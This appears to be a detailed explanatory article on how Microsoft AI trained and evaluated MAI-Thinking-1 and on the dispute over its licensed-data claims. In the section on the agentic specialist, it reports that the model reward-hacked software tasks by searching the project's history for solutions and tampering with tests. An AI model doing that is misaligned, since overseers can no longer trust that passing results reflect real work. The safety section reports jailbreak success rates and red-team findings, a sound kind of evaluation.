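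Training on very long texts uses chips inefficiently, so Microsoft AI left it until the end. In its experiments on smaller models, this delay barely reduced quality. One model trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then had a short extension of about 100 billion tokens at the full length. On texts of 128,000 tokens, it did as well as a model that had trained at that length for a trillion tokens. Most of the improvement came within the first tenth of the extension, which suggests that the model was adapting skills it already had. Microsoft AI gave MAI-Base-1 a longer schedule than the experiments called for, which used more compute, because it was less sure how text length would affect reinforcement learning. An appendix to the technical report lists the last phase as 140 billion tokens instead of 150 billion.

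### Chips, computing power and time

Microsoft AI pre-trained the model at one site on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips. It did most of the training for MAI-Thinking-1 in Microsoft's data centers in Phoenix, Arizona. The GB200 chips come in racks of 72, with very fast connections inside each rack. Microsoft AI used 64 per rack and kept the rest as spares. With 512 experts in a layer, each of the 64 chips could hold eight, so a token never had to leave the rack to reach its experts.

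Some hardware is bound to fail in a run of this size. Microsoft AI wrote its own training software, YOLO ("You Only Launch Once"), which regularly saved the model's state and switched to standby machines after a fault. Microsoft AI also made the training exactly repeatable, so that two runs with the same hardware and settings would produce identical models. This slowed training somewhat but made errors much easier to trace. The loss jumped several times early in pre-training and recovered without intervention.

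Microsoft AI reports that 90.0 percent of pre-training time was productive and the other 51 hours were lost. Chips running below their normal speed accounted for 18 of those hours, the largest share. Training stopped for another 14 hours, and the system spent 6.5 hours repeating work done since the last checkpoint.

The model card gives no training time, but these figures are enough for an estimate. If 51 hours were 10 percent of the total, pre-training took about 510 hours, or three weeks, of which 459 hours were productive:

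510 hours × 8,192 chips ≈ 4.2 million GPU-hours

The amount of computation provides a check. The usual rule of thumb, applied to active parameters, gives:

6 × 34.7 × 10⁹ parameters × 30 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add roughly 8 percent given the model's dimensions, for a total of about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Microsoft AI rates each chip at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and reports utilization of about 20 percent, so the chips together performed about 4.1 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. At that speed, the work takes about 460 hours. The close match with 459 hours is partly luck, because the utilization figure is rounded, but it makes a large error in either estimate unlikely. The essay *Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1* says the training took months, which cannot be right for pre-training unless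 Microsoft's figures are badly wrong.

Mid-training added about 10²⁴ operations, which would take 0.6 million GPU-hours at the same efficiency. The actual time was probably higher because long texts slow the chips down. By this estimate, the three phases together took nearly 8 × 10²⁴ operations and at least 4.8 million GPU-hours.

Developing the model took far more computation than that. By the same rule of thumb, the two models in the data-mix experiment together took about 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations, almost as much as pre-training MAI-Base-1. Microsoft AI also trained several thousand small models to compare mixtures, and it ran the ladders and the earlier generations. A company trying to copy the result could skip some of this because Microsoft has published what it learned, but it would still need the chips and people who can keep them working.

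### How the base model compares

Microsoft AI compared MAI-Base-1 with open-weight base models on four sets of texts that it believes none of the models had trained on. It measured bits per byte, a form of loss (lower is better) that allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers.

| Test | MAI-Base-1 | Kimi-K2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active / total parameters | 35 billion / 1 trillion | 32 billion / 1 trillion | 49 billion / 1.6 trillion |
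| Code | 0.2441 | 0.2478 | 0.2401 |
| Questions and answers | 0.4421 | 0.4459 | 0.4344 |
| STEM | 0.3978 | 0.4038 | 0.3939 |
| Mathematics | 0.3844 | 0.3853 | 0.3788 |

MAI-Base-1 beat Kimi-K2, a Chinese model of about the same size, on all four tests, though only narrowly in mathematics. It also beat Google's Gemma 4 31B and the older DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro scored highest on every test. This is a strong result for the first large base model that Microsoft AI has documented in this detail.

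The comparison somewhat favors Microsoft, because Microsoft AI had chosen its architecture and data to do well on these same tests, and the code test consists of its own training software. The lead over Kimi-K2 is small enough that this advantage might explain it. The comparison also includes no closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, because most developers' APIs do not provide the probabilities needed to calculate loss. The results show that Microsoft could pre-train a base model close to the best open ones, but not how far the company still was from the base models behind OpenAI's products.

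## How MAI-Thinking-1 learned to reason, and how it scored

Developers often teach a base model to reason by fine-tuning it on worked solutions from a stronger model and then improving it with reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI skipped the first step. It reports that its model had not seen any reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, when reinforcement learning began. The model had to find useful steps by trial and error.

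### Learning from checkable answers

Microsoft AI started with a plain-text prompt from DeepSeek's work on its R1 model. The prompt describes an assistant that thinks a question through before answering, and it ends where the thinking should begin. The base model continues the text with something that looks like reasoning. Most early attempts at a hard problem fail, but a few reach the right answer. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely, and over many rounds the model learns the habits that lead to right answers.

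The main reward depends on the result, not the quality of the reasoning. For a mathematics or science problem, a program or a language model acting as a judge compares the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, a computer runs the model's code against a set of tests.

Microsoft AI published excerpts that show how the model's reasoning changed. One problem from a 2024 mathematics competition asks for the sum of the three values of k that give a function exactly two lowest points. A weaker version of the model guessed values by combining numbers from the question, and answered 704. A stronger version derived four candidates (8, 32, 200 and 512), rejected 512 because it gave only one lowest point, and correctly answered 240. In programming tasks, stronger versions regularly ran tests on their work, while weaker ones made only basic checks. Microsoft AI chose these examples,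 so they don't show how common each habit was.

### Scoring a group of attempts

The training method is a modified form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. The model being trained, called the "policy", makes many attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Some older methods instead need a second model to predict how well an attempt should do.

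Each attempt earns a reward:

R = task reward + 0.5 × language score − 0.25 × length penalty

The language score starts at 1 and falls by 0.005 for each non-English word in the reasoning. Microsoft AI added it because mixed-language reasoning tended to appear when training was becoming unstable. The length penalty depends on how hard the problem is:

length penalty = share of attempts that succeed × tokens used ÷ maximum tokens

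A long answer to an easy problem therefore costs more than an equally long answer to a hard one. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage:

A = (R − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The example below uses four invented attempts at one problem, with a maximum of 8,000 tokens. The task reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and half of the attempts succeed.

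| Attempt | Answer | Tokens | Non-English words | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 2,000 | 0 | 1.469 | +1.11 |
| 2 | Right | 6,000 | 20 | 1.356 | +0.88 |
| 3 | Wrong | 4,000 | 0 | 0.438 | −0.93 |
| 4 | Wrong | 8,000 | 0 | 0.375 | −1.06 |

The average reward is 0.909 and the standard deviation is 0.505. The algorithm makes the tokens in attempts 1 and 2 more likely and those in attempts 3 and 4 less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the algorithm reinforces a mistaken step in attempt 1 as much as a good one. Good steps get more reinforcement than mistaken ones only over many attempts, because they appear more often in successful ones.

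In the real training runs, a full group had 128 attempts. To save computation, Microsoft AI first generated 16 and dropped the problem unless 1 to 12 of them succeeded (between 5 and 80 percent). It then generated the full group and kept it if the success rate was between 10 and 80 percent. When every attempt succeeds, the rewards differ only because of length and language, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation would turn those small differences into large advantages.

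### Limits on each update

An algorithm that changes the model too much after one batch of attempts can ruin it. GRPO limits the change through a ratio, r, which is the probability that the current model gives a token divided by the probability that the model gave it when it wrote the attempt. With Microsoft AI's settings, training tries to maximize this quantity:

average over all tokens of min[ min(r, 50) × A, clip(r, 0.4, 2.5 + k) × A ]

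If r falls outside the range, "clip" moves it to the nearer limit. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective stops improving once the token is 2.5 + k times as likely as before. For a token with a negative advantage, it stops improving once the token is only 0.4 times as likely.

In standard GRPO, both limits are fixed. Microsoft AI first let k vary between 0 and 2.5, which moves the upper limit between 2.5 and 5. This limit mainly affects rare tokens, because a token with a probability of 90 percent cannot become 2.5 times as likely. A token with a probability of 1 percent can rise to 2.5 percent when k is 0 and to 5 percent when k is 2.5.

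Microsoft AI uses k to control entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If entropy falls too low, the attempts become nearly identical and the algorithm has little to compare. If it rises too high, the attempts become erratic. After each training step, the system raises k by 0.25 if entropy is below a target of 0.3 and lowers it by the same amount if entropy is above. Adding an entropy bonus to the objective is more common, but it worked less well in Microsoft AI's tests.

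The second change was the cap of 50 on r. Standard GRPO sets no limit on r when a token from a bad attempt has become more likely since the model wrote it. A few such tokens can dominate an update and cause a sudden, damaging change in the model's parameters. The cap excludes any token whose probability has grown more than fiftyfold.

Microsoft AI also increased the maximum length of an attempt in stages, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, and removed the length penalty at the last stage. The company reports that scores kept rising "log-linearly" over many thousands of training steps, meaning that each doubling of the number of steps added about the same number of points.

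### Generating attempts and updating the model

The largest reinforcement learning job ran on 4,864 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Of these, 4,096 generated attempts and 768 updated the model's weights. Generating an attempt is slower because the model has to write it one token at a time, while the training software can process a finished attempt all at once.

The two groups of chips work at the same time, so some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Microsoft AI discards any that are more than 40 updates behind.

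The groups also run different software. The pre-training software, YOLO, updates the weights, while the open-source program SGLang generates the attempts. Even with identical weights, the two can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which makes r wrong. In a mixture of experts, a small difference may also send a token to different experts. These errors add up over long attempts, and early in the project they made some runs collapse.

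To reduce the errors, Microsoft AI used the same numerical precision in both programs and recorded which experts each token had used, so that YOLO could use the same ones. SGLang also picked each token only from the most likely candidates, which together covered 97 percent of the probability. YOLO had to exclude the same tokens, because otherwise training could collapse within a few steps.

### Restarting from the model's own solutions

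After a collapse, engineers often could not just reload an earlier copy of the model, because the damage had begun many steps before it became visible. Microsoft AI used self-distillation instead. It collected successful solutions from the failed run, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the mid-trained model on them, and resumed reinforcement learning from there.

Microsoft AI used the same method to carry progress over to newer base models. An early model in the series learned to reason without examples, and later ones began by learning from their predecessors' solutions. So the claim that the model learned to reason from scratch is true of the whole series of training runs, but not of every base model in it.

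About a million solutions were enough for the new model to match the old one. A much larger set brought little benefit and risked making the model too rigid to explore new approaches. Solutions from several late stages of a run worked better than solutions from the final stage alone, probably because they were more varied. Including solutions that ended in wrong answers worked about as well as using only correct ones. Microsoft AI had plenty of correct solutions and used only those.

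### Three specialist models

Microsoft AI trained three specialists separately, which let its teams work in parallel. They used the same basic method with different tasks and rewards.

The STEM specialist had the longest training. Its main dataset contains more than 5 million problems from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competitions and commercial suppliers, 58.5 percent of them in mathematics. Microsoft AI rewrote most multiple-choice questions to require a full answer, because a model can guess the right option. It also looked for errors in the answer key. When its strongest solver usually gave a different answer from the key, an AI judge compared the two answers without labels showing their source, and Microsoft AI dropped the problem if the judge chose the solver's. A separate set of 160,000 competitive programming problems came with tests and limits on time and memory.

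The agentic specialist learned to complete tasks by using tools over many steps. For software engineering, Microsoft AI began with 102 million pull requests on GitHub and found 4.87 million linked to a description of a problem. It turned 265,617 of these, from 94,044 projects, into working practice environments. The tasks had the same form as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The model could run commands and edit files, and it earned the reward if its changes passed the tests. For general tool use, Microsoft AI created more than 150 simulated services, such as travel booking, with 130,000 tasks.

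In its model card, Microsoft AI credits the model's coding ability to "8M+" reinforcement learning environments, about 30 times as many as it built from pull requests. The company built others by generating new problems for projects whose original descriptions or tests were inadequate, but does not say how many. The 8 million may also include STEM problems, which the agentic specialist trained on alongside its programming tasks. The STEM problems improved the specialist's tool use, while the agentic tasks did not affect its STEM results.

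In software tasks, the model could earn the reward without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. It sometimes searched the project's stored history for the real solution or interfered with the tests. Microsoft AI removed the later history, hid the tests until grading and used a language model to look for further cheating. Microsoft AI acknowledges that some kinds of test tampering are hard to prevent.

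The helpfulness and safety specialist was trained on tasks with no single right answer. Its rewards came from a model trained to predict human preferences, from AI judges and, where possible, from automatic checks such as counting words. On factual questions, confident right answers received the largest reward, confident wrong answers received the largest penalty, and declining to answer received neither.

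Microsoft AI gave any unsafe answer the minimum reward, however good it was otherwise. Simply adding these rewards together might have given a well-written answer to a dangerous request a good total. In one audit, the preference model gave at least 3 points out of 5 to 87.8 percent of the answers that broke safety rules. Microsoft AI also penalized needless refusals, since a model can avoid unsafe answers by refusing almost everything.

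### Merging the specialists

To combine the specialists, Microsoft AI fine-tuned one model on solutions from all three. It balanced the mixture by number of examples instead of length:

| Specialist | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| STEM and competitive programming | 56% | 89% |
| Agentic tasks | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

STEM solutions were on average more than 20 times as long as the helpfulness and safety examples, so they made up most of the tokens. Microsoft AI found that this did not harm helpfulness or safety. A short final round of reinforcement learning produced MAI-Thinking-1, improving safety and style and reducing needless refusals. That round included a few STEM and programming problems, because without them the model slowly got worse at difficult reasoning.

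### Benchmark results

Microsoft AI compared the model with several competitors, using scores that their developers had published. The table shows some of the results, in percent:

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | – | – | – |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 94.5 | – | – | – | 96.4 | – |
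| HMMT February 2026 (mathematics) | 84.9 | – | – | – | 92.7 | 95.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.5 | 90.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 87.7 | – | – | – | 89.6 | 93.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (agentic) | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 66.7 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (agentic) | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (agentic) | 52.8 | – | 53.4 | 57.7 | 58.6 | 55.4 |

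The model did best in competition mathematics, but it led Sonnet 4.6 on AIME 2025 by the equivalent of less than half a problem on a 30-problem test. That lead also depended on a limit of 256,000 output tokens. With a limit of 128,000, it scored 95.0 percent, slightly below Sonnet's published score.

The scores of MAI-Thinking-1 and Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro differ by about four of the 731 problems, so Microsoft AI is justified in calling the two "toe-to-toe" on that test. The description does not apply to agentic coding in general, because MAI-Thinking-1 was 7 points behind Opus on SWE-Bench Verified and 19 points behind on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line.

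Microsoft AI attributes the Terminal-Bench score to not having trained the model in environments made for that kind of work. MAI-Code-1-Flash, the much smaller model for GitHub Copilot, scored 54.8 percent on the same test in Copilot's harness. That makes the explanation plausible, although the different harness may account for part of the gap.

MAI-Thinking-1 compares least favorably with Kimi K2.6, which beat it on all seven tests for which Microsoft AI lists both scores. Before reinforcement learning, MAI-Base-1 had narrowly beaten Kimi-K2, an earlier base model of similar size from the same developer as K2.6. If K2.6 is still about that size, Microsoft AI's claim of state-of-the-art mathematics and coding "for its weight class" conflicts with its own table. Microsoft AI's post-training may have been weaker than its pre-training, although Kimi's developer could also have improved its base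 model since Kimi-K2.

Microsoft AI itself ran more tests on both MAI-Thinking-1 and Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet led by one to six points on eight of the 11 tests that covered knowledge, instruction following, long texts, tool use and health. MAI-Thinking-1 had one large lead, 69 to 50 on IFBench, which uses instructions that a program can check the model followed. It had been trained on many instructions of that kind, and Sonnet was slightly ahead on the other two instruction-following tests.

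Microsoft AI openly reported how much such practice can matter. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 60 percent on MRCR, a test of finding and copying passages in long texts, where the best result was 95 percent. Microsoft AI then trained a much smaller model on 1,000 similar examples, and it scored above 90 percent. The company decided that the test was too easy to train for and gave it less priority.

Another Microsoft AI page, in the company's showcase of new models, lists a score of 95.9 percent on AIME 2025, which matches neither score in the technical report, and a context of 200,000 tokens instead of 256,000. It also lists a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, without a score or test conditions. The figures may belong to an earlier version of the model. The technical report is the better source because it describes how Microsoft AI ran its tests.

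### The blind comparison with Claude Sonnet

Microsoft AI also hired Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters, to compare answers without knowing which model had produced them. The 1,276 tasks were all in English, and 30 percent were conversations with several turns. Some prompts were written specially and others came from the logs of Microsoft's consumer Copilot. They covered tasks such as answering questions, brainstorming and writing. Microsoft AI left out logged prompts that needed a coding environment or other tools, so the results provide little evidence about the model's agentic work.

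Raters first checked each answer for problems and then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale from −1.5 to 1.5.

| Opponent | MAI-Thinking-1 won | Tied | Lost | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 6% | 45% | +0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 5% | 52% | −0.07 ± 0.06 |

Microsoft says on its launch page and Microsoft AI's product page that raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet, but in the showcase Microsoft AI describes the models as "at parity". Microsoft AI does not explain the ±0.06 in the technical report, but it is about the size of a 95 percent margin of error for this many ratings. If that is what it is, the preference for MAI-Thinking-1 is probably real but barely exceeds the margin of error.

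The average preference is also very small, about a seventh of one 0.5-point step on the scale. MAI-Thinking-1 won about 50 more comparisons than it lost, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in seven. "Slightly preferred" is accurate, and "on par" fairly describes the practical difference. By the same standard, raters slightly preferred Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1, a result that Microsoft AI left off its launch page.

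Raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet because they found it more concise and relevant and liked its style and tone better. They saw no clear difference in accuracy, completeness or instruction following. Microsoft AI had trained the model with a style guide that discouraged long introductions, flattery and dense text, and this seems to have worked.

### Safety tests

Microsoft AI measured how often MAI-Thinking-1 gave safe answers to dangerous requests and how often it helped with harmless ones on sensitive subjects. Microsoft AI judged the model better than Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight categories. The largest gains were in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in self-harm, and in elections and politics.

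The company also used about 9,500 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The table shows the share that succeeded, so lower is better:

| Model | Simplest prompts | Intermediate prompts | Most elaborate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 4.4% | 17.6% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 13.9% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0% | 17.4% | 25.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7% | 15.0% | 26.4% |

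MAI-Thinking-1 resisted adversarial prompts about as well as its competitors, whose results also benefited from their providers' safety filters. Microsoft AI calls the attacks' success rates low, but more than a quarter of the most elaborate prompts worked.

Red teams, which try to make a model misbehave, tested successive versions in more than 2,170 scenarios. Across the top-priority problems they found, the rate of successful attacks fell by about 22 percent between the first tests and the final version. It fell by about 30 percent for child safety and 20 percent for mental health. Microsoft AI does not give the success rates themselves.

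Separate tests by Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside companies found that the model was less safe in several less common languages than in English. Further training closed much of the gap. The red team did not test the model's use of tools, which is a serious omission because Microsoft promotes the model for agentic coding. Microsoft also left out structured tests of whether the model could give someone dangerous new capabilities.

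### Where the model stood in June 2026

Microsoft AI did not compare MAI-Thinking-1 with the strongest models available at its launch. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April, according to the software company Lushbinary (2026), whose comparison put Opus 4.8 first on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's July audit of that benchmark reported a top score of 80.3 percent, more than 27 points above MAI-Thinking-1's.

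Artificial Analysis combines ten tests into an overall index. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026) reproduces the ranking from May 31, two days before Build. Opus 4.8 led with 61 points, followed by GPT-5.5 with 60. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 57 and Kimi K2.6 had 54. MAI-Thinking-1 was not yet out, but it would probably have scored below Kimi K2.6, which beat it on every test they shared. The index also includes GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench, two of the tests on which MAI-Thinking-1 was weaker. In June 2026, MAI-Thinking-1 was a capable model some way behind the leaders, which is consistent with Suleyman's target of reaching the state of the art by 2027.

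*Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* noted that nobody had yet published an independent evaluation of the model, so this placement depends on Microsoft AI's own tests. Several of those tests were also becoming less useful for comparing new models. By late October, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* listed AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench as "Legacy Evaluations". By November, Microsoft had a new base model, MAI-2 Base, which scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test of text prediction, where lower is better. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reported that this was close to the score of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI's newest models scored below 0.8.

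## June 2026: the dispute over licensed data and training from scratch

At Build, Microsoft gave business customers two reasons unrelated to test scores to trust MAI-Thinking-1. It claimed to have trained the model on "commercially licensed" data and without distilling another company's model. The technical report that Microsoft published with the model contradicts the first claim, which Microsoft removed from its product pages on June 8. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger, although Microsoft stopped making the strongest version of it for all seven models.

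### What Microsoft promised

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, quoted the product page on launch day. Microsoft AI wrote there that it had trained MAI-Thinking-1 on "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data, without distillation from third-party models". It used the phrase "clean and appropriately licensed data" for MAI-Code-1-Flash. In the launch post, Suleyman claimed "zero distillation" for the whole model family and wrote that Microsoft did not rely on "unlicensed or opaque data".

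Licensing matters to a buyer because of copyright. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, and a developer that loses a lawsuit may have to pay damages or change a model that its customers have built products on. If the owners of the text had all agreed to its use, most of that risk would disappear. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Targets Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model* described the launch as a pitch to companies worried about this risk, and noted that Microsoft had not yet explained how it licensed all the data. ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft's first reasoning model arrives with a provenance pitch* also described the launch as aimed at corporate legal and compliance departments.

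Buyers also worry about distillation for other reasons. A distilled model learns indirectly from its teacher's training data, which the teacher's developer may never have disclosed. AI companies also commonly forbid customers from using a model's outputs to build a competing model, so distillation can break a contract.

In the keynote, Suleyman said that the absence of distillation "means" the model has a "commercially licenced data lineage", according to Microsoft AI's transcript. That does not follow, because a developer that avoids distillation has a better idea of what went into its model but may still have copied the material without a license.

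### What the technical report describes

In the technical report, Microsoft AI describes its training data as a mixture of "publicly available and licensed human-generated data". Anyone can read "publicly available" material, but its owners have not necessarily given permission to copy it. The web pages came from Microsoft's own crawler, a program that visits sites and saves their pages, and from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web.

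| Pages remaining | Microsoft's own crawl | Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.2 trillion | About 300 billion |
| After removing unwanted pages | 794 billion | – |
| After removing exact copies | 423 billion | – |
| After removing near-copies | 190 billion | 24.2 billion |
| General English pages that passed the quality filter | 4.6 billion | 2.8 billion |

The first cut, from 1.2 trillion pages to 794 billion, removed adult material, piracy sites and pages that broke Microsoft's policies, among others. None of the steps that Microsoft AI describes for web pages checks whether the owner had granted a license. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* points out that Common Crawl's terms give users no rights to the pages it stores, so Common Crawl could not have granted a license for the owners. It supplied 11 percent of the pages left after near-copies were removed, but 38 percent of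 the general English pages that passed the quality filter.

Microsoft licensed some of the data. It acquired books and journals from various providers, partly through direct agreements with publishers, and bought other datasets after checking who owned them and what uses the owners allowed. Microsoft AI does not list these datasets, citing "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons". Books and journals made up 3.1 percent of the pre-training tokens, but other categories may also include licensed material, so outsiders cannot calculate the licensed share.

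More than half of the pre-training data was code, mostly from public GitHub repositories. Many programmers publish their code under open-source licenses, which allow copying on conditions such as crediting the author. Others attach no license, so readers have no general permission to reuse the code. Neither fits the usual meaning of "commercially licensed". *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* reports that Microsoft pre-trained "primarily on licensed material", but the technical report does not support this.

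### Why obeying robots.txt is not a license

Microsoft AI emphasizes that its crawler follows robots.txt, a file in which a site's operator lists the pages crawlers should avoid. Operators can also add tags to individual pages to limit how search engines and AI developers use them. Obeying these signals is better than ignoring them, but it does not give Microsoft a license to use the content.

A license is permission from the copyright owner, usually for particular uses and often for a fee. Without one, copyright law bars others from copying the work unless an exception applies. Under robots.txt, a crawler may instead take any page that the site's operator has not blocked, so an operator who has never heard of AI training appears to consent to it.

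The operator may not own the text, either. Forum users generally keep the copyright in their posts, but they cannot edit the forum's robots.txt file. If someone copies a newspaper article onto another site, the newspaper's restrictions do not protect that copy.

### The discrepancy and the June 8 edits

Willison initially hoped that Microsoft had built the first generally useful coding models without "an unlicensed dump of the web". He then read the technical report and added a correction, writing that MAI-Thinking-1 had "the same licensing problems as all of the other major LLMs". He apologized for not looking more closely before publishing.

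The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* discussed his finding and argued that Microsoft did what every other AI company does while marketing its data as especially clean. It compared relying on robots.txt to assuming that anyone with an unlocked door consents to a break-in. The headline is fair because, although some web pages, including Wikipedia's, carry open licenses, Microsoft could not plausibly have had licenses for billions of pages from an archive that grants none. On June 5, WinBuzzer's *Training Details For Microsoft New In-House AI Models* (2026) reported that Microsoft had not yet reconciled its marketing with the technical report.

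Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1 Flash Data Card* already listed "publicly available, commercially licensed, and crawled web data" as separate kinds of material, a distinction that Microsoft's marketing blurred. The card also traced the crawled data to the MAI-Thinking-1 base.

On June 8, Microsoft changed the launch post and the pages for both language models:

| Page | Wording on June 2 | Wording after June 8 |
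|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1, on data | "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data" | "clean, traceable and enterprise-grade data" |
| MAI-Thinking-1, on AI-written text | "AI-generated content excluded from pre-training" | Removed |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash, on data | "clean and appropriately licensed data" | "clean, traceable and enterprise-grade data" |
| Launch post, on all seven models | "hill-climbing from the bottom with zero distillation" | Removed; "We don't distill from other labs" appears instead |
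| Launch post, on the laboratory | "We train from scratch" | "We train our reasoning models from scratch" |

"Traceable" is a much weaker promise than "licensed", because a company can know which site a page came from and still have no permission to use it. Customers also cannot trace the data themselves while Microsoft keeps its list of datasets confidential.

Microsoft removed the word "unlicensed" from one paragraph of Suleyman's post but kept another in which he denies using "unlicensed or opaque data" and calls the datasets "appropriately licensed". It also left "commercially licenced" in the keynote transcript, without a note about the change.

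Microsoft marked the edited pages as updated but did not explain the new wording. Microsoft AI revised the MAI-Thinking-1 page again on August 12 and kept "traceable", still without an explanation. As of early December, Microsoft does not appear to have explained the new wording anywhere else.

### The EU data summary

Microsoft disclosed more on August 12, when it brought MAI-Thinking-1 to the European Union. EU law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) names Common Crawl, Wikipedia and GitHub's public repositories as large public sources, and states that the data include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent.

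The most heavily used websites include blogging platforms, social networks, news outlets, scientific publishers, document-sharing services and online stores. Many are based in China or Japan. Microsoft AI does not name individual sites beyond the large public sources.

The form also separates datasets licensed by copyright owners or their representatives from private datasets obtained in other ways, such as through data brokers. Microsoft AI used both kinds. So not all the data that Microsoft acquired from other companies was licensed by the owner, although Microsoft AI writes that it checked the rights to use it. It calls this material "commercially acquired", whereas the data card for the coding model used "commercially licensed". The deals are confidential.

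According to the summary, the crawler was Bingbot, which also collects pages for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It gathered the training pages between February 2024 and December 2025. Opting out is harder than it appears from the technical report, because a site that blocks Bingbot completely can also lose its place in Bing's search results, though Microsoft offers page tags that give owners finer control. Microsoft AI writes that it checked crawled data against robots.txt and left out pages behind paywalls or passwords, but it is unclear whether the robots.txt check covered the pages from Common Crawl.

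In the summary, Microsoft AI gives June 2 as the model's release date but says some of the data was collected as late as July 2026. Either it trained the August version further, or the July date is wrong.

### The legal position

Training on unlicensed data is not necessarily illegal. According to The Decoder, Microsoft is probably relying on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

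By December 2026, US courts had not settled how fair use applies to language models. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), two judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025, but one of them warned that copying works for training would often be illegal. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of court cases from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its decision does not settle the question for models like Microsoft's. Authors and news publishers are also suing Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Authors Alliance, an organization for writers, reported in November that the combined lawsuits were still pending.

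WinBuzzer reports that the US Copyright Office left room for fair use in some cases but rejected a blanket defense for commercial models trained on large amounts of copyrighted work. The office also considers how a developer obtained the data, which could help Microsoft because it excluded known piracy sites and respected opt-outs. EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining that does not apply where owners have reserved their rights, so opt-out signals have a more definite legal role there.

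A buyer who accepted the original claim could have assumed that these questions did not apply to MAI-Thinking-1. Given the correction, the model carries much the same kind of copyright risk as other large language models, though careful filtering may reduce it.

### What "from scratch" means

Training a model from scratch means starting with random parameters instead of another model's weights. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Base-1 this way, drawing most of the starting values from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. In 2025, by contrast, Microsoft made MAI-DS-R1 by modifying a finished model from DeepSeek.

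Microsoft AI developed MAI-Code-1-Flash from a partly trained version of MAI-Thinking-1 rather than from scratch. MAI-Thinking-1 is Microsoft's own model, so the company inherited nothing from a competitor this way. The revised launch post no longer says that the image, transcription and voice models were trained from scratch. It does not explain how Microsoft started them, but the omission alone is not evidence that Microsoft used another company's weights.

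Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 Data Card* mentions synthetic captions, which are image descriptions written by an AI model. Training on such captions can pass on some of the captioning model's knowledge, but it does not teach an image generator to copy another generator's pictures. The captions also do not explain the edit.

### Testing the claim of no distillation

Microsoft distilled from its own models. It trained new versions of MAI-Thinking-1 on earlier versions' solutions and used the same method to merge its three specialist models. This conflicts with a literal reading of "zero distillation" but is consistent with the narrower phrase "without distillation from third-party models". It does not reduce Microsoft's independence, provided the earlier versions had not learned from a competitor's answers.

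The EU summary supports that condition. Microsoft AI writes there that it did not use publicly available general-purpose models "to create synthetic outputs for direct training", and that its own unreleased models produced the synthetic data. As with MAI-Code-1-Flash, it used Copilot logs as prompts but did not train the model to reproduce Copilot's answers. Outsiders cannot confirm these claims without seeing the data.

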